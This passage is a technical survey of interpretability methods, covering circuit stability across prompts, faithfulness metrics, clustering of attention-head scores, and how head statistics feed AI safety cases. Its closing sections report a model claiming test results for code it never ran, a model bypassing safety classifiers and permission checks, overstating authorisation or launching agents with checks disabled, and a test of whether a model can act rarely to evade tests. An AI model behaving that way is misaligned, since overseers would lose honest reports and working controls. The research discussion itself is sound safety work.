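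Wu, Tonin and Cevher cite the 2025 version of this paper as having shown that paraphrased prompts can yield dramatically different circuits. In the 2026 version's averages, however, paraphrasing has the mildest effect of the three changes. This doesn't contradict Wu, Tonin and Cevher's own finding that different templates activate different circuits, because they compared circuits from single prompts, whereas each circuit in the table comes from scores averaged over a whole dataset. If a model uses different routes for different templates, an averaged circuit can contain them all and stay the same under any paraphrase that preserves the mix. A stable average circuit is therefore compatible with either one mechanism or several, so the evidence for template-specific circuits has to come from the single-prompt experiments.

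Some of the most striking disagreements are between circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two methods for finding an indirect object circuit produced circuits of nine and six connections that shared only one, a Jaccard index of 0.07. But all seven circuits that Méloux and colleagues compared on this task gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. If neither circuit reproduces the behaviour, the difference between them is not evidence about how the model produces it.

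Better scoring can remove some of the instability. The refined form of edge attribution patching, which Méloux and colleagues used for most of their circuits, moves the input in small steps from the comparison prompt to the original, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies it by the total change in the activation. This goes wrong if the activation changes most where the output is least sensitive to it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead multiply each step's gradient by the change in that step, a quantity called conductance. One of their examples comes down to three steps:

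| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in activation | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Average gradient × total change | | | | 2/3 × 5/3 = 1.11 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 |

The true effect is 0.67, but the older score would rank this component above another in the same example that has a true effect of 1 and is scored correctly. To test the new method, which uses conductance, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from each of several larger datasets and compared the circuits from each sample, keeping templates separate. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, conductance produced circuits that overlapped across samples at least as much as the older method's, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful. So at least part of the variation between samples came from the scoring method.

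### Dividing by a very small number

Noise also affects the measures researchers use to judge a circuit, so a wide spread in scores does not necessarily mean that the circuit describes a minority of prompts and fails badly on the rest. Miller and colleagues computed faithfulness separately for each indirect object prompt. The circuit recovered close to 100% of the full model's logit difference on few of them, and on some the figure was above 10,000%.

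Wu, Tonin and Cevher found equally extreme values even when they looked for a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over different prompts can't be the main cause. They define the model's behaviour $Q_M$ as the change in its preference for the right answer between the comparison prompt and the original, and $Q_C$ as the same change when only the circuit responds to the new prompt. Unfaithfulness is the distance of their ratio from 1:

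$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right| = \frac{|Q_M - Q_C|}{|Q_M|}$$

A perfect circuit scores 0. In one set of subject-verb agreement prompts, most scored close to that, but one prompt scored about 20. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Full model, $Q_M$ | Circuit, $Q_C$ | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prompt | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Strong prompt | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

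The circuit is equally far from the model on both prompts. One score is 80 times the other only because the model hardly responds to the weak prompt. In the real data, too, high unfaithfulness was associated with small $Q_M$ across prompts, while the plain gap between circuit and model tended to grow with $Q_M$.

A second effect makes weak prompts look even worse. Suppose a circuit contains a task's main connections, which contribute 0.76 on a strong prompt and 0.04 on a weak one, while thousands of minor connections outside it contribute 0.04 in total on each. The circuit then captures 95% of the behaviour on the strong prompt but only 50% on the weak one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher observed this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and call it selective contribution scaling. The prompts do differ, but in strength, since the same connections are the largest individual contributors on both.

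They recommend dividing total circuit behaviour by total model behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did, so that weak prompts count for less. In the table, this gives (0.21 + 0.60) / (0.01 + 0.80) = 1. The circuit gets a perfect score despite being wrong by 0.20 on both prompts, because the errors cancel. Averaging the individual scores gives 10.1, which is no more helpful. Dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by total model behaviour gives 0.40 / 0.81, or 0.49, and avoids both problems.

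Division doesn't explain all the variation. Miller and colleagues found that prompts with the repeated name first scored systematically higher than prompts in the other order, which random weak prompts wouldn't produce. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also describe a failure that involves no division, in which a circuit from one agreement prompt reversed the model's preference on another. The full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With the prompt's own circuit, the right form was 0.07 higher, but with the other prompt's circuit it was 0.22 lower. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. The swap worked reasonably well in the other direction, where the right form was 0.26 higher, compared with 0.35 in the full model. This is a single pair of prompts from different templates, but it shows that circuits with little overlap can't always replace each other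 the way they did across word frequencies.

### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Transfer tests on circuits check whether the same connections work on other prompts. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether a head's output on one prompt carries the same computation into another. The experiments used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

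Quirke first selected heads that passed three common checks:

1. Ablating the head harms one type of question more than others.
2. A simple classifier can read the type of question or operation from the head's output.
3. After ablation, restoring the head's original output on the same prompt repairs the damage.

The fourth test moved the head's output from a prompt for one operation to a matched prompt for another. If the output carries the operation, the model should switch to the first prompt's answer.

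For clock times in Qwen, restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control that moved the output between prompts with the same operation raised the corresponding score by 1.34, so the first increase does not show a successful transfer. The head was apparently carrying general information about its prompt. All eight heads and groups of heads that Quirke lists as passing the first three checks failed the fourth. Some had no effect, some had an effect in the wrong direction, and for others the controls had just as large an effect.

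Such a failure isn't evidence that a head uses different mechanisms on different prompts, because a head that follows the same rule everywhere could also fail the test. For example, a name mover that copies "Mary" outputs information about Mary, so moving that output to another prompt would transfer the name but not the copying operation. The failure does undermine the claim, inferred from the first three checks, that the head stores a reusable operation such as "add".

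The test is also hard to pass, because the second prompt explicitly asks for a different operation. Quirke checked the method on a known task representation in Qwen. Inserting it into a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the representation never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Overriding worked clearly in one of three small models trained for the purpose. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that portable representations are absent. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

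Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found representations that carry over between prompts. They compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with lists of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it favoured, and looked for heads that favoured words describing the task. On both kinds of capital-city prompt, one head in Llama 3.1 8B favoured "cities".

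On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. Yang and colleagues then took the heads' average outputs from one style of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into prompts that contained no task, such as "Japan:". Outputs from the two styles improved accuracy by similar amounts, whereas outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not.

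These results are compatible with Quirke's. Yang and colleagues inserted a task where there was none, the setting where Quirke's method also worked. They chose heads that name the task, while Quirke chose heads whose removal hurts performance. Yang and colleagues also used averages over many prompts, which remove most of the information specific to any one prompt.

The shared heads could also explain why wording matters so much. Accuracy at finding antonyms, for example, could differ fourfold between prompts. When the model answered correctly, more of the shared heads were active and their outputs were larger. Strengthening these heads fixed some of the failed prompts and increased the support that later heads gave to the correct answer. On this account, good and bad prompts often engage the same mechanism to different degrees.

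The 73% figure calls for some caution because heads were selected by whether their top words name the task. This favours heads that respond to the task's meaning, which instructions and examples share by design. A head also qualified if, on just 10% of prompts, one of its top ten words was on a list of task words. Depending on the task, these heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, so much of the mechanism may lie elsewhere. Yang and colleagues also cite Davidson and colleagues, who studied a different kind of task representation and found that instructions and examples rely on mostly distinct heads.

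### Evidence that separates the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Noise | Repeated samples of one type of prompt differ as much as samples of different types, and the differences shrink with more prompts or exact scores. |
| Redundancy | Each circuit works on the other type of prompt. Ablating either route alone does little on both types, and ablating the two together does a lot. |
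| Change of strength | The same signals are present on both types in different amounts, and increasing them on the weaker type restores the behaviour. |
| Change of mechanism | Removing a specific signal harms one type of prompt and spares the other, even with backup heads held fixed, and a different signal has the opposite pattern. |

The comparison with repeated samples takes the least effort of these checks and should come first. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to attribute most of the apparent specialisation in their study to noise before they ran any transfer test. By the same comparison, noise is a poor explanation for the two groups of agreement templates that Wu, Tonin and Cevher found.

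A successful transfer between circuits doesn't rule out a change of mechanism, because the same connections can carry different signals on different prompts. The connections for head 9.9 in GPT-2 small seem to do this between the two name orders. Detecting this kind of difference requires removing or exchanging the individual signals.

Differences in strength can also be hard to separate from differences in mechanism. Yang and colleagues gave a model examples meant to pair products with their makers, but one of them, "Hwasong-6: North Korea", also fits a pairing of products with countries. When asked about the Bluesmobile, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". In prompts with this ambiguous example, the heads for the maker task were less active and those for the country task were more active. Each head changed only in strength, but the model ended up doing a different task.

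In Yang and colleagues' tests, strengthening the right heads repaired only some of the failed prompts. The unrepaired prompts are a sensible place to look for a different mechanism, unless the intervention was strong enough to cause failures itself. When they used the same technique to switch a model from JavaScript to Python, a moderate increase worked 90% of the time, but a larger one made the model repeat the word "Python".

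## Testing whether per-input scores come from more than one group

All of these comparisons start with types of prompt that a researcher has already named, such as rare and common words or the two name orders, so a group that nobody thought of would go unnoticed. A researcher can instead search the per-input scores for groups and then work out what the members of each have in common. Standard statistical tools exist for this search, but none of them can identify a mechanism. The head scores in the examples are invented.

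### The procedure

1. Store a table with one row per input and one column per head. Record whatever else is known about each input, such as its template, name order and length, and set some rows aside.
2. Plot the distribution of each head's scores.
3. Test each distribution for more than one peak.
4. Fit models with one group, two groups and so on.
5. Choose the number of groups.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on other samples of inputs, and check that the same inputs still end up together.
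7. Intervene on the rows set aside in step 1, to find out whether the groups differ in mechanism.

Step 7 needs fresh inputs because sorting scores into groups creates a difference even where there was none. If a researcher cuts a bell curve at its mean, the averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart. With 100 scores, that gap is about 13 standard errors in an ordinary significance test.

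The usual tool for step 3 is Hartigan's dip test, from 1985. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of scores at or below $x$. For a distribution with one peak, this cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve $G$ of that kind:

$$D = \min_{G\ \text{one peak}}\ \max_x\, |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

The p-value is the share of samples from a flat distribution that have a dip at least as large as the observed one. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the groups, but it detects only separate peaks. Running it on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level can be expected to produce up to seven false alarms, so the threshold has to be stricter when there are many heads.

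Step 4 usually means fitting a mixture model, in which each score comes from one of several unlabelled groups. With $K$ bell-shaped groups, the density is

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, N(x;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of inputs in group $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The fitting program starts from a guess, calculates the probability that each score belongs to each group, re-estimates the groups using those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle.

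An extra group can't make the best fit worse, so step 5 needs a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of scores and $L$ the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. Lower is better. Each extra group adds three parameters, which costs 20.7 points with 1,000 scores. A lower BIC for two groups means that two bell curves describe the scores better than one, by more than the penalty.

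The gap statistic does a similar job for k-means, a simpler method that places $K$ centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Let $W_K$ be the remaining spread of the points around their centres. Then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{flat}}[\ln W_K] - \ln W_K$$

where the first term is the average for points scattered evenly over the same range. The usual rule picks the smallest $K$ whose gap is at least that of $K+1$ minus a standard error. A large gap means that the points are more tightly clustered than evenly scattered ones.

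### How far apart the groups must be

Scores from two groups don't always form two peaks. If the groups are normally distributed with equal size and spread, the curvature of the combined density at the midpoint is proportional to $a^2 - 1$, where $a$ is half the distance between their means, in within-group standard deviations. A valley requires positive curvature, so there are two peaks only if the means differ by more than two standard deviations. At exactly two, the plot still has one peak, even though the difference between the groups accounts for half the variance in the scores.

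| Distance between means | Peaks | BIC advantage of two groups, 1,000 prompts | Inputs assigned to the wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1 | −20 | 31% |
| 2 standard deviations | 1 | −1 | 16% |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 | +104 | 7% |

The third column applies to scores that follow the two-group distribution exactly. At a separation of two standard deviations, BIC barely favours either one group or two with 1,000 prompts. With 5,000, it would favour two groups by about 70 points, although the dip test would still have no second peak to detect. BIC can distinguish the groups only because the fitted models treat each group as bell-shaped.

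Small groups are harder to see. If one group contains only 10% of the inputs, its mean has to be about 3.3 standard deviations from the other group's before a second peak appears.

Combining scores from several heads can make separate groups easier to detect. If ten heads' scores each differ by one standard deviation between two groups, and vary independently within each group, a suitable weighted sum of the scores differs by 3.2 standard deviations. The sum would then have two peaks, even though no single column of the table would. Golowasch and colleagues' neurons similarly illustrate the risk of examining one measurement at a time.

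### One group that looks like two

The opposite error is to find several groups where there is only one. Suppose a head's scores follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common and larger ones are steadily rarer. The scores form one group with one peak, but a single bell curve fits them so badly that, with 1,000 scores, using two typically improves the BIC by more than 400 points. Even with 100 scores, the improvement would typically be more than 30 points.

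The psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran demonstrated the problem in 2003 for growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time. They simulated a single population with skewed measurements, and a two-group model scored better than a one-group model on the standard criteria. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* distinguishes using these models to find real subgroups from using them to approximate an oddly shaped distribution with several bell curves. Researchers often use the same fit statistics for both purposes, and then interpret groups that are only part of the approximation.

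Head scores are likely to be skewed, since many heads do little on most inputs and a lot on a few. Including single-group models with skewed shapes among the candidates partly corrects for this. Skew is also less likely to cause a false positive in the dip test, because skew alone doesn't create a second peak.

Two clear peaks in the scores don't necessarily mean two mechanisms. For example, one rule could produce both states of the dormant heads that Guo and colleagues studied. Testing more prompts would only confirm that the groups exist. Step 7 addresses whether they differ in strength or in mechanism.

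### Clustering prompts by their connection scores

Rai and colleagues applied a version of this procedure to circuits. Their table has a column for each connection between components instead of each head. The method works as follows:

1. Score every connection on every prompt, which gives each prompt an attribution vector.
2. Replace the vector with a yes-or-no list that marks the smallest set of connections holding 99% of the prompt's total absolute score.
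3. Reduce each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the prompts vary most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means.
5. Find a circuit for each group and test it on held-out prompts.

Step 2 helps avoid mistaking a difference in strength for a difference in mechanism, because doubling all of a prompt's scores leaves its list unchanged. Step 2 also discards the signs, so a connection that helps on one prompt and hurts on another looks the same on both. Rai and colleagues got similar results without this step.

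Rai and colleagues first tested whether the method could separate whole tasks. The mixtures contained two tasks for GPT-2 small, three for Qwen2.5 7B and four for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1,000 prompts each. The gap statistic gave seven, seven and eleven clusters, respectively, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. As a baseline, they randomly divided the same prompts into groups of the same sizes. In GPT-2 small, circuits from the random groups worked on both tasks, while each circuit from a cluster worked on one task and scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other.

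Separating variants of one task is a harder test. The model seemed most likely to use different mechanisms for the two variants in each of the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. Clustering separated the variants in all seven pairs. Every prompt in the indirect object pairs fell into a cluster made up mostly of its own variant, as did 87% to 99% of prompts in the entity binding pairs, compared with 50% for random assignment.

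The circuit results were less decisive. In four of the seven pairs, different clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random splits showed such a boundary in two pairs. With only seven pairs, this difference is weak evidence, because a lead at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if clusters and random splits were equally likely to show a boundary. On the remaining pairs, where circuits had transferred in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random splits.

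Rai and colleagues also had to supply the number of groups. Within a task, the gap statistic produced too many groups, with a median of ten for sets that contained two or three variants. They therefore fixed the number at the true count and describe choosing it automatically as an open problem. The gap statistic probably overcounts because it compares the data with evenly scattered points. Real attribution vectors can be uneven without forming separate groups, and adding clusters then reduces their spread faster than it would for evenly scattered points.

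The search also started at two clusters, so it could not have identified a single group, and k-means splits data even when there are no separate groups to find. When some prompts separated their items with commas and others with full stops, each cluster contained equal numbers of both, so the split reflected either some other difference or no real difference. When the prompts asked about eight positions in a list, the first and last positions mostly formed their own clusters and the middle positions were spread across the rest, as might happen if the model's processing changed gradually along the list.

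Some clusters agree with other evidence. GPT-2 small's clusters roughly followed the order of the names in the prompt, as did Franco and colleagues' prompt-specific circuits. But in Qwen and Llama, prompts with the two name orders fell in the same cluster. Rai and colleagues treat all such clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right given the baseline.

### Ramps and steps in single neurons

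Neuroscientists have long argued over a similar inference from averages, and the choice of candidate models mattered more than the amount of data. In the experiments, a monkey watches moving dots, decides which way they are drifting overall and looks towards one of two targets. During the decision, the average firing rate of many neurons in the brain's lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually rises or falls. The standard interpretation is that each neuron tracks the accumulating evidence.

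But sudden steps can also average out to a ramp. If a neuron's rate starts at $r_0$ and jumps by $\Delta$ at a random time $T$ on each trial, the average rate at time $t$ is

$$\bar r(t) = r_0 + \Delta \cdot P(T \le t)$$

which rises in a straight line if all jump times are equally likely. The average would then describe no single trial.

In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted both accounts to the spikes (electrical pulses) of 40 neurons on individual trials. In their ramp model, the firing rate drifts with random fluctuations until it reaches an upper limit. In their step model, it jumps once, up or down. They compared the models using a criterion that, like BIC, balances fit against complexity. The step model scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons, and the evidence was strong for steps in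 25 neurons and for ramps in six. The step model was also much better at predicting how the variance of the responses changed over time.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) replied in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* that the comparison was unfair to the ramp model, because steps could occur at any time while every ramp had to start at the same moment. They estimated that the monkey weighed the evidence for only about 70 to 310 milliseconds in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If the start of that period varied from trial to trial, the ramp model would fit badly even if the neurons ramped.

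Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a second way the comparison was biased against ramps. A falling ramp in the model could keep dropping toward zero, so it implied almost no spikes late in a trial, whereas real neurons settle at a low but steady rate. They simulated ramping neurons using the original model, and the comparison correctly chose ramps with one exception. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to these rates. Every neuron still ramped, but the comparison now strongly favoured steps.

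The original method had passed a validation test because the test data came from the same restricted ramp model and so lacked the late spikes. The real data fitted this diagnosis, as the method had classified five of the nine neurons whose low rate was under 2 spikes per second as ramping, compared with four of the other 31.

The original team then tested a ramp model with a baseline rate. *No cause for pause* (Latimer, Huk and Pillow, 2017) reported that the ramp model fitted about half the neurons better and the step model fitted the other half better. The team maintained that their conclusions stood, partly because the step model still fitted better when they used only the early part of each trial. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski and colleagues, 2019) also found a roughly even split after giving the ramp model a baseline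 and a more flexible output. For many neurons, however, the fitted ramps fluctuated so much that they were hard to distinguish from steps, and the paper suggests that the two categories may be less distinct than their names imply.

New recordings later provided better evidence than refitting the old ones. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined their activity into one signal for each decision. The signal wandered from moment to moment, and its variance and correlations over time were close to those expected from gradual, noisy accumulation. This is good evidence against a sudden step in the population as a whole, but weaker evidence about single neurons, because the signal is a weighted sum over neurons. Latimer and colleagues had noted in 2015 that neurons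 stepping at different times could together produce a ramp.

Sometimes the comparison is inconclusive. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, about half of single trials fitted a ramp best and half a step. The researchers called this ambiguous and relied on other evidence, which favoured ramps. The comparison can also need more data than expected. In simulations from *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain*, it identified the true model from 40 trials only 68% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Reaching 80% took about 160 trials, or 320 with realistic noise. As the simulated ramps became noisier, the method misclassified more of them as steps.

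Researchers can measure a head's score on a prompt directly and run the prompt again, whereas a neuron's underlying firing rate has to be inferred from random spikes, and no trial can be repeated exactly. But researchers who study heads still risk comparing a flexible two-group model with an unrealistic one-group model. A sensible precaution is to simulate scores from one mechanism, including the skew, lower limits and measurement noise seen in the real data, and count how often the whole procedure reports two groups. Researchers can also run the procedure on a model known to use two mechanisms, such as the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained as a positive control, to see whether it finds two groups.

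### From raw scores to a verdict

Suppose a researcher scores three heads on 1,000 indirect object prompts, half in each name order, and sets another 400 prompts aside. The table begins like this:

| Prompt | Name order | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABBA | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | BABA | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | ABBA | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | BABA | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

All three heads have an average score of 1.0. Counting the prompts in each range of scores shows how different they are:

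| Score | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 79 | 0 | 34 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 387 | 393 | 173 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 34 | 239 | 293 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 34 | 145 | 293 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 387 | 88 | 173 |
| Above 2 | 79 | 135 | 34 |
| Peaks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BIC advantage of two groups | about 1,430 | over 400 | about −1 |

Head A has two obvious peaks, and the dip test rejects a single one. The mixture model finds equal groups with means of 0.2 and 1.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is 0.68 overall and 0.04 within the groups. Because the groups barely overlap, the BIC advantage is easy to calculate:

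$$1000\left[\ln\frac{0.68}{0.04} - 2\ln 2\right] - 3\ln 1000 \approx 1447 - 21 = 1426$$

The first term in the brackets is the gain from the narrower curves, and the second is the penalty for specifying which group each prompt belongs to. The same groups appear in every new sample and match name order almost perfectly.

The researcher then looks at the attention pattern and finds that the head gives the right name about 10% of its attention on ABBA prompts and 90% on BABA prompts. The head's score is about twice the attention weight on that name. When the researcher raises the weight to 0.9 on the held-out ABBA prompts, the average score rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The researcher concludes that the two groups are real, but that the head copies the name in the same way in both and only the strength differs. Earlier components might still use different signals to direct the head's attention in the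 two name orders, as they seem to do for head 9.9.

The plot of head B's scores has one peak and a long tail, so the researcher fits a single exponential curve as well as the two bell curves. The exponential has one parameter, compared with five for the two bell curves, and its BIC is at least 27 points better. There is therefore no evidence of a second group, although BIC would suggest one if the exponential were left out. The head could still use two mechanisms that produce overlapping scores.

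For head C, the researcher cannot tell whether the scores come from one group or two. They would fit two groups with means of 0.6 and 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts the means two standard deviations apart, but they would fit a single, slightly flat-topped population equally well. The two models have almost the same BIC, and the difference would typically change by about 9 points between samples of 1,000 prompts, so the preferred number of groups would often change too. If the researcher accepted two groups anyway, about 160 of the 1,000 prompts would be in the wrong one, which would make any comparison between the groups less accurate.

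Scoring 5,000 prompts would probably make BIC favour two groups, but it wouldn't rule out the flat-topped population, which has the same shape. Comparing the scores by a recorded feature would help far more. If the two groups corresponded to name order, for example, their averages would differ by 0.8, with a standard error of only 0.025. If name order, template and length all fail to separate the scores, and the other heads' scores do too, the researcher has no basis for choosing which held-out prompts to intervene on. It is still useful to report how large a split the test could have found. Equal, bell-shaped groups three standard deviations apart would have given two groups an advantage of about 100 points, so a split that large is unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

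## Head statistics in safety arguments and the checks they need

A researcher can learn a lot from an explanation that fits most prompts, but an argument that a model is safe has less room for exceptions, because the harm may come from the prompts that the explanation doesn't fit. In some industries, developers must present this kind of argument as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice formally began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and a growing number of researchers want AI developers to adopt it.

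### The internal evidence in Anthropic's reports

AI developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. For the section on the model's internals in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's activation at a single token into a description in words. The section contains no head scores. A version of Claude used this tool to search individual transcripts for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. In one coding session, the model reported that one of its two strategies for a browser game "wins decisively" in test runs. It had no way to run code, and the descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

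Reading single transcripts avoids the problems of averaging over prompts, but these findings don't show how common a behaviour is, because Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning. The tool is also trained to write descriptions from which a second network can reconstruct the activation, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are accurate.

Judging by its work on two models, average attention-head scores seem to play little part in Anthropic's published safety arguments, though other developers may differ. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model uses interpretability as one input to an alignment assessment, alongside simulated scenarios,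 monitoring and external testing. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used interpretability to conclude that the model was aware of breaking rules when it took certain reckless actions.

Regulation could make this kind of evidence more important. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considers mechanistic interpretability the obvious source for such an account. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, doubt that current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

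### Heads linked to refusal

Researchers outside the developers' safety teams do use averaged head scores to study safety, mostly to find the heads that make a model refuse harmful requests. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes one such score, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024. Let $s(h,x)$ be the amount by which head $h$ raises the probability that the model refuses harmful prompt $x$. The score is

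$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \max\big(0,\ s(h,x)\big)$$

Setting negative effects to zero prevents them from cancelling positive ones, but it also removes them from view. Four invented heads show the result:

| Head | Effect on the probability of refusal | Plain mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 on every prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Opposing | −0.3 on every prompt | −0.3 | 0 |
| Mixed | +0.3 on half, −0.3 on half | 0 | 0.15 |
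| Steady | +0.15 on every prompt | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The score doesn't distinguish the opposing head from the idle one, or the mixed head from the steady one. Opposing heads seem to exist, since *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small share of heads in reasoning models push strongly against refusal. The score also makes small fluctuations look important. A head whose effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 scores about 0.02.

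The choice of prompts matters as much as the scoring formula. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) looked for safety heads in models that handle both images and text. It used 100 harmful examples that the model had refused, and excluded heads that also scored highly on 100 harmless ones. This is a reasonable way to study successful refusals, but a safety case also needs evidence about harmful requests the model fails to refuse.

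*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, some safety-related heads lose their signal, while others stay active even though the model complies. A head's average on ordinary harmful prompts doesn't show whether it will stay active under a jailbreak.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that safety shouldn't depend on a handful of heads. That seems sensible, but it is hard to tell from average scores how many heads are involved. A short list of the heads with the highest averages may account for most refusals but omit heads that matter only for an unusual kind of request.

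### Why rare cases change the arithmetic

Suppose a head raises the probability of refusal by 0.01 on average over 10,000 harmful prompts. It may add 0.01 on every prompt, or 1.0 on 100 prompts and nothing on the other 9,900. In the second case, removing the head would make the model comply with all 100 requests, even though the head would rank low in most tables of average head scores.

Tests of behaviour also have trouble with rare cases. If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

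$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 3,000 prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a model that received ten million similar requests a day would fail on about 10,000 of them.

The limit applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 prompts were in Welsh, the limit for Welsh prompts alone would be 9.5%, and if none were in Swahili, the test would set no limit for Swahili. The prompts must also be independent. Thirty requests, each reworded 100 times, would provide less evidence than 3,000 separate requests, and possibly little more than 30 separate requests would.

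Failure rates well below 0.1% occur in practice. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it also launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 3,000 independent completions would have a 74% chance of containing no cases.

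A model could also deliberately take a harmful action so rarely that it appeared in large-scale use but not in a smaller test. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could do this by asking it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. It took the action at a non-zero rate when the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one. Otherwise it never took the action in 4,000 samples per setting, even when the prompts varied enough to provide a natural source of randomness. This is mildly reassuring about one way of evading tests, but not evidence against failures that are rare because their triggers are rare.

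### One behaviour, several defensible circuits

Even a claim about the average can depend on who did the analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale tested whether competent analysts with the same model and software would report the same thing. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. Mahale fixed the design and decision rules in advance, then varied seven choices, including the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

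Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the computation was spread. If $q_c$ is the share of analyses that led to statement $c$, the chance that two of them disagree is approximately

$$F = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

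The result was 73%. The analyses most often stated (41%) that the behaviour depends on a widely distributed circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common statement (28%) was that it depends on a sparse circuit mainly in late layers.

Part of this contradiction comes from circuit size. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which from the published counts must be the early-layer one. Small circuits more often led to the late-layer one. Mahale therefore repeated the comparison among circuits of equal size, using a statement that named only the layers:

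| Comparison | Pairs of analyses that disagree |
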